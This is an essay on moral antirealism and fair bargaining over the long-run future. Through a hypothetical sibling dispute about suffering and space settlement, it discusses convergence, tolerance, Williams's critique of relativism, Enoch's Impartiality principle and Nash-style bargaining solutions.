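# Moral antirealism and fair bargaining over the long-run future

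## Antirealism, non-universal values and the long-run future

Moral antirealism is the view that no moral claim is true independently of anyone's attitudes. Antirealists can still care strongly about how the world goes, and some care about what happens long after they die. Suppose Ruth wants, far more than anything else, for the far future to contain as little suffering as possible, but thinks no fact makes this aim binding on everybody. Her brother Owen wants a galaxy full of life, even with the pain that life brings, and Ruth doesn't believe he is mistaken. She is deciding how to spend a large inheritance. She could fund a movement that hopes to take control of humanity's expansion into space and run it her way, pay for books and teaching that might persuade people like Owen, or look for terms that she and Owen would both accept.

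### What an antirealist denies

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this kind of independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon regardless of opinion, and we could all be wrong about that, but its value of $1,000 depends on opinion, since it would be worth more if we all thought so. Realists think the wrongness of torture, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on opinion.

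Antirealists deny, for different reasons, that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or feels. Error theorists think that moral judgements are meant to be true but never are, because the world contains nothing that could make them true. Atheists take the same view of "God loves you". Expressivists, who belong to a wider family called noncognitivists, think that moral sentences express attitudes and don't describe anything. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this kind of view, compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Later expressivists, called quasi-realists, looked for ways to keep calling moral claims true. Subjectivists think that moral claims are straightforwardly true or false, but that somebody's attitudes make them so. In the crudest version, "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". In more careful versions,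 it is about what the speaker would want after better information and reflection. Relativists think that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group, so "stealing is wrong" can be true in one society and false in another.

Relativism belongs on this list only when it traces moral variation to people's attitudes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who thinks that different duties bind different castes because the universe is built that way is both a relativist and a realist.

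Ruth's own position also combines two separate views. She is an antirealist, and she thinks that her values are non-universal, meaning that other rational agents need have no reason to share them. Some constructivists arguably hold the first view and reject the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* broadly defines constructivism as the view that facts about what we believe, desire or choose determine whether our judgements about what to do are correct, with no prior normative reality behind them. This seems antirealist, but Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist who follows Kant, thinks that the act of choosing commits us to certain rules. Roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she argues that we confer value on our ends when we deliberate. Our ends therefore get their value from our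 capacity for rational choice, so we must value that capacity in ourselves and, to be coherent, in everybody else. On this argument, a mafioso cannot justify his conduct and so fails as a rational agent, whatever he wants.

Sharon Street's constructivism owes more to Hume and contains no such guarantee. She holds that a person's reasons depend on the values they happen to start with, so a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering would have reason to torture people.

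Philosophers disagree about how to classify these views. John Rawls presented Kantian constructivism as an alternative to both realism and antirealism. Korsgaard calls her version "procedural realism", David Copp counts his as realist, and Street counts hers as antirealist. Much of the disagreement is over the word "realism", which some philosophers apply to any view on which there are moral truths and others only to views on which those truths are independent of minds. In the second sense, Korsgaard is arguably an antirealist, though she thinks that morality binds every rational agent. If she is right about that, Ruth is wrong about other people's reasons. Critics reply that something can be the condition of all valuing without being valuable itself. If so, Korsgaard's argument fails before it reaches any conclusion about other people. Ruth sides with Street, but Street has since explored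 whether all agents share the problem of attachment and loss, and whether an ethics of compassion might be the best solution to it.

If there are no ethical facts to discover, it may seem odd that Ruth thinks about ethics at all, rather than following her gut in each case. Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, describes the worry that this is like drawing maps of a territory that doesn't exist. Carlsmith guesses that ethics is an especially general way of deciding what to do, and was never map-making, even for realists. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes a related point against a recent defence of realism: we could know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do without that knowledge settling what to do. If so, Ruth would still have to decide what to do about her inheritance, whether or not realism is true.

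### Two senses of "universal"

A value can be universal in whom it concerns or in whom it binds. Ruth's concern covers every creature that can suffer, in any century and any galaxy, but her values are non-universal in the second sense because, as far as she can tell, they bind only those who share them. An egoist who thinks that every rational person ought to look after themselves first holds a principle that is universal only in the second sense, since it binds everyone but directs each person's concern to themselves.

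J. J. C. Smart is a real example of Ruth's combination. He was a utilitarian, so everybody's happiness counted. But in *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics*, Smart (1961) observed that on noncognitivist theories our ultimate principles depend on our ultimate attitudes and preferences. In a later book, Smart (1984) treated ethics as deciding what to do and persuading others, with no realm of ethical fact to explore.

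Ruth can count everyone's suffering equally without giving equal weight to everyone's values, though the two are easy to confuse. Owen's pain matters to her as much as anyone else's, but his wish for a crowded galaxy may matter to her only insofar as frustrating it would hurt him. So her impartial concern does not, by itself, give her a reason to compromise with him.

### Why the long run raises the stakes

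Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare theories of wellbeing in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A hedonist counts only good and bad experiences, while other people also count knowledge and friendship. Today these theories give much the same advice, since money, education and health serve both. Their advice would diverge in a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. The hedonist might fill the future with machines in a state of unbroken bliss, and the others might regard that future as empty of almost everything worth having.

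People who share a moral theory but weigh suffering differently can disagree as badly as people with different theories. Suppose that every settled star system will produce 98 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. Owen weighs the two equally, so he values each system at 98 − 2 = 96. Ruth gives suffering 100 times as much weight as happiness, so she values each system at 98 − 200 = −102, even though she and Owen agree on all the facts. Their disagreement is small if only one system is at stake, but if there are billions and value adds up across them, each sees the other's preferred future as a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this scale is realistic, and that a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a future that never leaves the solar system. They add that, from certain suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement might be a moral catastrophe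 however people divided up the stars.

All this would matter less if later generations could revisit the decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first periods of settlement to capture essentially all the resources humanity will ever have, and think this could begin within years or decades if AI drives an industrial explosion. The initial division of those resources might then last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adopts a definition of "global value lock-in" as an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to leave that set. A government could have an AI enforce a constitution, and keep copies of the original system to check that its successors had not drifted. Rulers who did not age would never hand over power to heirs with other ideas. And if star systems turn out to be much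 easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first may keep them.

Almost nothing in history has lasted like that so far. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. People in the past lost control of the future because they died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would reliably represent them afterwards. New technology could remove each of those limits. A regime would not need to be permanent from the start, since ten secure years might be enough to arrange twenty more, and those twenty to arrange another forty. The roulette analogy makes stability conceivable but is not evidence that it is coming, and MacAskill does not claim certainty. The estimate in Forethought's essay is that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons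 other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. A reduction of that size is enough for Ruth to want a say before the future is settled, and everyone who disagrees with her will want one too.

### Persuading, voting, averaging, bargaining

Ruth could try to defeat Owen, but if she would rather bargain with him, she can begin by trying to change his mind. An antirealist can do this honestly, by telling him things he didn't know about suffering or by pointing out where his commitments conflict. Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering, thinks in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that open argument often benefits both sides, because many people are glad to have heard a good argument. Ominous music and smear tactics only move support from one side to the other. Still, some people do not want their values changed by any means, and this isn't always stubbornness. Gandhi, for example,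 would have refused a pill that made him want to kill. Persuasion may also fail. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill find little reason to expect reflection to bring different people to the same view if antirealism is true.

Ruth and Owen could instead put the matter to a majority vote in which everyone has an equal say. If sixty people in a hundred side with Owen, the galaxy fills up. A two-option ballot can't show that Ruth's forty supporters care far more than Owen's sixty, or that the sixty would gladly have left half the stars alone in return for help with the other half.

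A third idea is to average the two views. This often makes sense for questions of fact. Tomasik imagines Alice, who thinks there are about 180 countries in the world, and Bob, who thinks there are about 210. Both do better by moving towards 195, because there is a true number and each opinion is some evidence of it. Tomasik thinks values are different because facts are the same for everyone, while wants vary from person to person. Ruth's weight of 100 is not a rough measurement of how bad suffering truly is. Averaging also still gives one sibling everything, and the choice of average decides which one. The ordinary mean of 100 and 1 is 50.5, which makes a star system worth 98 − 101 = −3, so nobody should settle any of them. The geometric mean is 10, which makes a star system worth 98 − 20 = 78, so people should settle them all.

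Splitting the difference looks better when people are haggling over a single quantity. *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values* retells an example that the philosopher Avishai Margalit borrowed from the Bible. Abraham offers 300 pieces of silver for a burial plot, Ephron asks for 400, and a compromise "halfway" would be 350. But this averages their demands without changing what either man wants, so it is already a small bargain.

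In a bargain the parties keep their own values and, without having to establish who is right, look for an outcome that each prefers to what they would get with no deal. Tomasik's main example is close to Ruth's case. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most of the habitats go too. The two sides are racing to build the AI that will control the future, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat 0, so the race is worth 50 to each on average. Suppose the welfarists offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and to keep some copies of everything for the sake of diversity. If each side rates this outcome at 60, both do better with a certain 60 than with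 the race's average of 50.

Tomasik stipulated these numbers, and the deal works only because the two sides care most about different things. Its terms also depend on each side's chance of winning the race. If the welfarists had a 10% chance, the ecologists would expect 90 from the race and turn down 60. Tomasik accepts that bargains follow power, even though our intuitions favour an equal say for everyone. Such a settlement is a power-weighted compromise. A fair bargain would have to meet some further standard, such as equal standing between the parties, and it might give the weaker side more than it could have won.

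Why, then, should Ruth bargain with Owen, and why fairly, if she thinks his values have no claim on her and she might be strong enough to do without his consent? Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have imagined bargains between moral theories. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) examines a method in which a representative of each theory receives a share of your resources in proportion to your credence in that theory, and you do what the representatives would agree on. Ruth has no such credences, or none of the usual kind. Yet if she and Owen do reach terms, those terms could match, clause by clause, what some moral theory recommends. Would they then have put that theory into effect, although neither believes it is true?

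## What antirealism implies about agreement and tolerance

Ruth might hope that she and Owen will never need to bargain, because they would come to want the same galaxy if they both learned more and thought for long enough. If antirealism is true, there are no moral facts for them to discover. This gives her fairly good grounds for giving up that hope, though the argument needs more premises than it first appears to. Antirealism alone gives her no reason to stop pressing her values on Owen, though it can seem to if those values don't bind him.

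### Free parameters

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, come to agree on what makes a future good and be motivated to bring it about. Their discussion of antirealism focuses on subjectivism. The crude version ties morality to people's present preferences. A society can't come to share all of these, because they differ from person to person and many are about ourselves. Most people, for example, care more about avoiding their own starvation than a stranger's. More careful versions tie morality to a person's idealised values, the ones they would hold after learning more and reflecting in a way they accept. Two people's idealised values might coincide even if their present ones don't.

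They would coincide if there were one correct way to idealise a person and it led everyone to the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a subjectivist can't rely on this, because anyone who doubts that there are objectively correct values has much the same reason to doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect. And if Ruth doesn't accept the supposedly correct method, it's unclear why she should follow it rather than her own. Korsgaard would object to this, so the argument works only against antirealists who, like Ruth, side with Street.

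Moorhouse and MacAskill's next premise is that ethics has many free parameters, questions that the facts and the rules of logic leave open. They imagine two people who, each reflecting in their own way, have both become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. The two still have to decide what pleasure is, what sizes and types of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including a vast number that nobody has ever had. One might rank a serene contentment highest, and the other some ecstasy that no human brain could support. If antirealism is true, the experiences have no objective quality that could show either person to be wrong, and each could think that a galaxy devoted to the other's preferred experiences was mostly wasted.

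People who aren't classical utilitarians also need a theory of welfare, a view on whether anything besides welfare matters, and rates of exchange between different goods. If extra amounts of some good count for less and less, they need to specify exactly how quickly the value declines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are fifty such questions and that two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. Their chance of agreeing on all fifty is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent. With only ten questions it would be 35%. The true chance could be much higher, because people who agree about some questions will probably agree about others. Even so, people could agree about nearly everything and still not agree on a whole theory.

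Methods of reflection also leave some choices open. Ruth has to decide how hard to try to make her preferences consistent, and how much weight to give her intuitions when they clash with a simple theory. She also has to decide which arguments should persuade her and how far she is willing to move from her present values. Owen could answer differently without making any mistake of fact or logic, and their answers might lead them to different conclusions.

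Ruth and Owen are both human, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that humans share some preferences. But they think these preferences are far too weak to make people converge on the same future. They compare such convergence to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. It has to be this precise, in their view, because only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a near miss would lose most of it.

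Much depends on that last premise. Suppose that, in the example of star systems with 98 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, long reflection moves Ruth's weight on suffering from 100 to 55 and Owen's from 1 to 40. They are now much closer, but they still disagree about every star, because Ruth values a system at 98 − 110 = −12 and Owen at 98 − 80 = 18. If they had ended at 40 and 5 instead, they would have been further apart, yet both would want the stars settled, at values of 18 and 88. So imperfect convergence is sometimes enough, depending on whether both weights fall on the same side of the break-even point, which is 49 here. It is less likely to be enough once people can design the minds that will live there, because Ruth and Owen could then face choices with break-even points anywhere between 5 and 40, and they would disagree about those.

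Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn against taking comfort from how much people agree today. Two people who walk from the same spot in directions five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection, so perhaps we are still near the start of the walk, where people would be close together whichever way they were heading. The comparison assumes, however, that nothing pulls the walkers together on the way, which someone who expects convergence would deny. The argument removes a reason for expecting agreement, but it is weaker as evidence that people would actually drift apart, because nobody has yet reflected for long enough to find out.

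### One person, many idealised selves

Even without Owen, Ruth may have a problem, because there may be no single set of values that she would reach on reflection. Carlsmith illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its software. They could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that its values hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot, only a jumble of wants, habits and intuitions, some of them about our other wants. Idealisation is supposed to turn this jumble into coherent values. Because the process produces those values, we can't use them to check whether it went well.

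Giving Ruth all the facts may not be the right process, because a being that knew everything would hardly resemble a person. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to build intricate patterns of light among tiny mirrors, for reasons it can't explain to anyone with a smaller brain, and warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It isn't clear what would determine whether the being has seen something precious or turned into an alien.

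The order in which Ruth learned the facts might also matter, and so might what counts as learning. A novel could contain no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether reading it would be part of growing wiser, knowing that she would say yes afterwards. And if the facts Ruth has now don't determine what she should want for its own sake, it is hard to see why a complete set would.

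She could choose a method of reflection by her own standards. But she may be as torn about methods as about anything else, and it isn't obvious that her opinions about method should override her hatred of suffering. If a method she trusted implied that she should stop caring about suffering, she might sensibly drop the method. Asking which method her idealised self would choose doesn't help either, because someone who had been brainwashed might well recommend brainwashing. Any check on the process could itself be checked, and Carlsmith compares the search for a final check to a contest to name the largest number.

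Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013). Every experience changes the brain a little, and someone has to decide which changes count as reflection. Reading moral philosophy presumably does and brain damage presumably doesn't, but magic mushrooms and stirring sermons are harder to classify. For any moral view, one possible way to idealise a person is to have them adopt it. Tomasik compares our moral intuitions to a leaf blowing along the pavement, because it makes no sense to ask where the leaf really wants to go. A person may eventually settle on a view that further reflection wouldn't change, but there are many such views, and a student of biology might reach a different one from a student of philosophy.

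Tomasik also suspects that moral views become fixed early in life, perhaps as sexual tastes do, and reports having formed a core view, the importance of reducing extreme suffering, by the age of 19. If so, Ruth could have ended up with different moral views had she met the same ideas in a different order as a child, and she would have been unlikely to change them later. The evidence that moral views become fixed early is informal, mostly Tomasik's impression that people over about 25 rarely change theirs.

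Some outcomes are still more likely than others. Carlsmith thinks that few if any of our plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, which is enough to call those pursuits mistakes even if the selves disagree about much else. Similarly, some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. Tomasik suggests trying many starting points and methods to see which views recur, although the results would depend on which minds were included. Arbitrarily chosen minds might want more suffering about as often as less, but most minds that had evolved in societies would probably want less. This is modest good news for Ruth, since Owen is unlikely to end up wanting suffering for its own sake, but it doesn't tell her how much weight he would give to suffering.

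### What could still produce agreement

Some philosophers who reject a single true morality still think that human nature greatly limits the alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, David Copp holds that all societies have the same basic needs, such as maintaining their population and system of cooperation, so justified moral codes will be much alike. David Wong allows more variety. He thinks that any adequate morality will include some form of reciprocity, because people are fairly self-interested and have to cooperate, but that many moralities satisfy the constraints, typically sharing values but ranking them differently.

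Wong's description fits Ruth and Owen well. Human nature has led them both to dislike suffering and like happiness, and they disagree only about how to weigh one against the other. Wong and Copp rely on the needs of creatures who must live together and raise children, and it isn't obvious how far those needs would constrain people deciding what sorts of mind to create.

Reflection can remove disagreements that rest on mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. They think advanced AI would very likely correct many such factual errors, along with errors in reasoning that people acknowledge when shown them. If most moral disagreement rests on such mistakes, a well-informed world would be much more harmonious than ours. But two people can disagree without either having made a mistake,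 as Ruth and Owen do.

People may also decline to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Most of us would buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would find their idealised self undesirably alien and see no reason to obey it.

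Moral opinion seems to have converged over the past few centuries on issues such as slavery and democracy. Michael Smith and Michael Huemer take this as evidence for moral facts. On Huemer's account, people abolished slavery because it was unjust and they came to see that it was. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. In an experiment from the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgements converged when they had to describe what they saw to the group. Gifted speakers also sway people, and a ruling majority can leave a minority with few means of maintaining a different outlook.

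Hassan criticizes the argument for realism, but an antirealist can use the same material to explain how agreement could arise without moral facts. In a 1985 passage that Hassan quotes, Bernard Williams said that human beings might well converge in their ethical outlook. He denied only that they would converge because they were guided by how things actually are.

For Ruth, though, it matters a great deal how the agreement comes about. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite this as a case in which outward conformity eventually changed what people believed. Such pressure could unite everyone behind Owen's values as easily as behind Ruth's, or behind values that neither of them would accept on reflection. The pressure might also stop. If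 people hold liberal values partly because those values help industrial economies, support for them could weaken once human labour had no economic value. And much of the progress against cruelty and subjugation came about because the victims protested. The beings whose suffering worries Ruth most include chickens, which can't protest, and artificial minds, which might be designed never to.

Realists have their own difficulty. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence is more likely if realism is true, because there would be something to converge on, but that the correct morality would probably seem very strange to most people. Internalists hold that anyone who believes an act is wrong necessarily has some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people may prefer not to find out what morality requires, much as many of us avoid lectures about how much we should give to charity. Externalists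 hold that people can believe an act is wrong and not care, as when we accept that we ought to give and then keep the money. So if Ruth were a realist, she could hope that Owen would discover his mistake, but she couldn't count on him to act on it. As an antirealist, she can't hope for that discovery and can rely only on whatever psychology they share.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that we can put the question without the word "realism", by asking whether beings with very different starting points, including aliens and AIs, would come to the same view in good conditions. They doubt the popular answer that humans would converge with one another but not with anyone else. If the target is as narrow as they believe, shared human nature is too weak to lead all of us to it, and anything strong enough to do so would probably be a feature of the world that led other minds there too. They also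 resist the conclusion that someone who expects no convergence should simply seek power.

### From "not binding" to "I should give way"

If Owen won't change his mind, perhaps Ruth should yield. Arguments of this kind are common outside philosophy. Scorzo (2011) observes in *The Meta-Ethics of Normative Ethics* that people often defend religious toleration or abortion rights by saying that moral questions have no objectively right answers.

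The best-known attack on this way of thinking is *Interlude*, a short chapter by Williams (1993) first published in 1972. Williams calls the view "vulgar relativism" and breaks it into three claims. The first is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society". The second is that "right for a given society" means, roughly, that a practice helps that society to function. The third is that it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn another society's values or interfere with them. But the third claim uses "wrong" in a sense that is not relative to any society, which the first claim rules out.

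Williams shows how easily a relativist can slip from one claim to another. The relativist begins by saying that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti, a people of West Africa, then takes this to mean that human sacrifice was right among the Ashanti, and then that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, so outsiders had no business interfering. The theory allows at most that leaving the Ashanti alone was right for the outsiders' own society, because it helped that society to function. Williams doubts this, and in any case it isn't what the relativist wanted to say.

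Ruth isn't a vulgar relativist, since she relates values to persons and says nothing about what helps a society to function. But her argument for giving way has a similar gap. She infers that she ought not to press her values on Owen from the claim that they don't bind him, which requires a further premise, something like "nobody should impose values on a person whom those values don't bind". If she thinks this premise binds everybody, she has asserted the sort of moral truth she denies. If it is one of her own non-universal values, she can consistently act on it, but then she gives way because she dislikes imposing on people, and an antirealist without that dislike wouldn't have this reason to give way.

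The argument also applies to Owen, because his values don't bind Ruth either. If that required a person to yield, both would have to yield, and Ruth would spend her inheritance on filling the galaxy while Owen worked to keep it empty.

Williams adds that people can also disagree about how to treat those who disagree with them. Ruth might be tolerant and Owen a crusader, and antirealism can't show that either is mistaken. Williams's example is the Spanish soldiers who marched into Mexico with Cortez and were horrified by the Aztecs' sacrificial temples. He thinks it would be absurd to dismiss their horror as parochial, since it suggests that they saw the Aztecs as human beings, though they didn't always act as if they did. Perhaps the Spaniards had no right to be there, but that is itself a nonrelative moral judgement, and it doesn't settle what they should have done once they had arrived.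 Similarly, a burglar who finds the householder trying to murder somebody is not clearly obliged to keep out of it because he is trespassing. Williams isn't defending the conquest, and he acknowledges that many people have interfered with others more brutally than anything they were trying to stop. He claims that the nature of morality alone can't imply that nobody should ever interfere.

Antirealism doesn't favour the crusader either. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith compares a conflict of values, as a subjectivist sees it, to a fight between Clippy and Staply, a machine that wants to fill the world with staples. Each tries to create the world it wants, and the universe isn't "rooting" for either. Carlsmith feels that this picture leaves out something central to moral life. Even if the picture is accurate, it gives Ruth no reason to surrender to Owen or to crush him beyond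 those her own values already supply.

Wong once tried to supply the missing premise. His "justification principle," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, a society that prizes free speech might be unable to give a more communal society a reason to stop restricting its press, and under the principle would then have to leave it alone. Ruth might likewise have to leave Owen's plans alone, since he has all the facts and still doesn't share her weights. But Wong took the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist, and people who don't already accept it can dismiss it. It also gives poor guidance when both sides want the same thing, since Ruth could complain that Owen's settlement of the galaxy interferes with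 her and that he can't justify it to her.

In later work, Wong argues that any adequate morality will value what he calls accommodation, which includes learning from opponents, compromising with them, and not coercing them. He reasons that serious disagreement is inevitable and that one function of morality is to promote cooperation. This is a more promising basis for dealing with Owen, but it comes from the part of Wong's theory that applies to all moralities, not the relativist part.

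Antirealism might still make people gentler in practice. The Encyclopedia reports some evidence that relativists are more tolerant than objectivists, though evidence about how relativists tend to behave doesn't give anyone an argument for behaving that way. In a related way, MacAskill expects his own reflective preferences to be more likely to concern the whole cosmos if many kinds of mind would converge, and to be closer to ordinary common sense if they would not. Antirealism might make Ruth less ambitious too, but she wouldn't be contradicting herself if it didn't.

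Ruth knows that she would have had other values with other genes or another childhood. She can move towards other people's moral views, or she can keep her own and treat agreement as a means to a useful compromise. Tomasik sets out these two options and says the choice is up to us. If Ruth lowered her weight on suffering from 100 to 50 out of respect for Owen, she would be changing what she wants, although nothing she had learned showed that 100 was a mistake. She would be bargaining if she kept her weight at 100 and offered him half the stars.

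Tomasik prefers to keep the values and thinks they don't have to stop feeling morally important once we know where they came from, although some people find that their convictions then start to look like mere tastes. Similarly, we can go on enjoying chocolate after learning that evolution could have wired us to like elephant dung. And if we took away everything arbitrary in Ruth's genes and history, there would be no Ruth left to hold the purified values.

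Tomasik also considers treating the compromise itself as a new objective morality. One evolutionary account holds that tribal rules came to feel objectively right because people who felt that way obeyed them even when nobody seemed to be watching, and so were caught breaking them less often. Perhaps a worldwide compromise could come to feel objectively right too. Tomasik likes the effect this would have on cooperation but is not willing to go that far. A power-weighted compromise gives animals only as much say as their human sympathisers can win for them, so it may be the best outcome we can hope for and still not be right.

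### Is metaethics neutral about how to act?

Philosophers usually separate claims made within morality, such as "torture is wrong", from claims about what such judgements are. On the usual view, as Scorzo describes it, claims of the second kind don't affect claims of the first, so someone can deny that there are moral facts and go on condemning torture as before. A few philosophers disagree, including Scorzo, who argues that our moral commitments include a commitment to a form of realism, though he doesn't claim that this makes realism true. If he is right, Ruth's moral life is in tension with her metaethics, but it wouldn't follow that she should do anything differently about Owen.

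David Enoch's argument in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) would bear directly on Owen. It relies on a moral principle he calls Impartiality. Suppose two friends are spending the afternoon together, and one wants to play tennis while the other wants to see a film. Because only their preferences conflict, they ought to settle the matter by some even-handed method, such as taking turns or tossing a coin. Disputes about facts needn't be settled this way. If I know the way to Grandmother's house and you are mistaken about it, I needn't toss a coin over which road to take.

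Moral disputes seem to resemble the one about the road. The review of Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look after it while they search for its owner, and the other wants to torture it. Surely the first person should refuse to compromise. But if moral conflicts are ultimately conflicts of preference, as many antirealists think, Impartiality implies that the two should look for an even-handed solution. Enoch finds this unacceptable and concludes that those forms of antirealism are false.

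Ruth could accept the premises and draw the opposite conclusion. She thinks that she and Owen simply want different things, so if Impartiality is correct, she has a reason to treat him even-handedly. But she would then owe the dog torturer the same treatment.

The antirealist probably doesn't have to accept this implication, because Impartiality looks much less convincing outside Enoch's chosen examples. Manne and Sobel point out in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* that if you have two watches and want to keep both, and I have none and want both of yours, you don't owe me one. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you don't have to mix in some dog food. A lacrosse fan doesn't have to become indifferent about the result because someone else supports the other team. Enoch accepts that the principle has exceptions, and has suggested in discussion that other moral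 considerations may hide its force in such cases. Manne and Sobel reply that he gives no evidence of this hidden force.

Manne and Sobel think that the friends should compromise because both would rather spend the afternoon together, whichever activity they choose, than spend it apart. Moral conflicts can have the same structure. Suppose that two people can save a child only by acting together, but they disagree about which way of doing it would be morally a little better, and arguing hasn't settled the matter. Manne and Sobel say that they should toss a coin, which seems right whatever one thinks about moral facts. The need to act together seems to explain these cases better than the difference between preferences and facts does.

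Antirealism combined with a moral principle can have practical consequences that neither has alone, as Enoch's argument shows if we grant him Impartiality. In that sense metaethics is not neutral. It is still neutral in the sense that antirealism alone does not require even-handedness, since an antirealist can reject Impartiality, and for one who accepts it, the requirement comes from that principle.

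Ruth and Owen are not much like the two friends, because either of them would gladly take the whole galaxy if they could get it without a fight. They become more like the friends if a fight would be so damaging or risky that both would rather settle. Each then has a reason to look for terms, as would a realist who was certain that Owen was wrong. But that reason doesn't by itself favor fair terms, because Owen might prefer a settlement to a fight even if it left him with a single star.

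## How bargaining solutions divide a contested future

Even if Ruth and Owen would both rather settle than fight, they could settle in many ways, from giving Ruth all but one star to giving Owen all but one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one settlement from all those two parties could reach, and economists have since proposed several others. These methods give exact answers once we put numbers on what the parties want. Most of them also depend on how well each party would do without a deal, so the parties' relative power affects the result.

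### The available deals

Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists make a good worked example because he gives a formula for the deals open to them. Each side rates deals from 0 (defeat) to 100 (total victory). If the welfarists rate a deal at 30, they like it exactly as much as a gamble with a 30% chance of total victory and a 70% chance of defeat. These ratings can't be used to tell whether a welfarist at 30 is happier than an ecologist at 30.

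Call the welfarists' satisfaction W and the ecologists' satisfaction E. The feasible set contains every pair of W and E that the two sides could jointly reach, and Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that its outer edge is the curve

E = 100 − W²/100.

If the welfarists get nothing, the ecologists get 100. Raising W from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by only one point, since the welfarists can start with the insects that ecologists care about least. Raising W from 90 to 100 takes away the ecologists' last 19 points. Every deal on the curve is Pareto efficient, while any deal below it could be improved for one side without hurting the other. That includes even the deal that both sides rated at 60, because the ecologists could have had 64 without the welfarists losing anything.

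Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that theorists usually let the parties agree on gambles too. For example, a couple who can't choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin. Allowing gambles makes the feasible set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the set.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they strike no deal. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race, the disagreement point is W = 20, E = 80. Kıbrıs points out that a deal needs everyone's consent, and that any one party can bring about disagreement alone. A deal must therefore be individually rational, meaning that it gives each party at least its disagreement payoff. The ecologists will insist on E ≥ 80, so W²/100 can't exceed 20 and W can't exceed √2000, or about 44.7. The welfarists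 will insist on W ≥ 20, so E can't exceed 96.

That leaves a long stretch of the curve, from (20, 96) to (44.7, 80), where both sides do at least as well as they would by racing. Self-interest doesn't determine which of these points they agree on. Suppose each side names a demand, and both get what they asked for only if the demands are compatible. Tomasik notes that every point on the stretch is then an equilibrium, since a side that asked for more would prevent a deal and a side that asked for less would get less.

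In some conflicts, no compromise is better for both sides than the gamble of fighting, if the fight itself wastes nothing. Suppose Ruth and Owen can decide only how many star systems to settle, and every system will contain the same mix of happiness and suffering. Both have linear values, so if they settle a fraction f of the systems, Owen's satisfaction is 100f and Ruth's is 100(1 − f). The edge of their feasible set is a straight line, and the gamble of fighting lies on it. They could still gain by avoiding the waste of a fight, or by finding something else to trade, such as how people settle the systems.

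### Nash's solution

Nash set out four conditions that he thought a bargaining rule should meet. The outcome should be Pareto efficient. Symmetry requires that the parties get equal amounts if the feasible set and the disagreement point both look the same when the parties swap places. Scale invariance requires that the physical deal stay the same if we measure one party's satisfaction in different units, for example by scoring the welfarists from 0 to 200. Contraction independence requires that if some options turn out to be unavailable, the parties still choose the deal they would have chosen before, as long as it is still possible.

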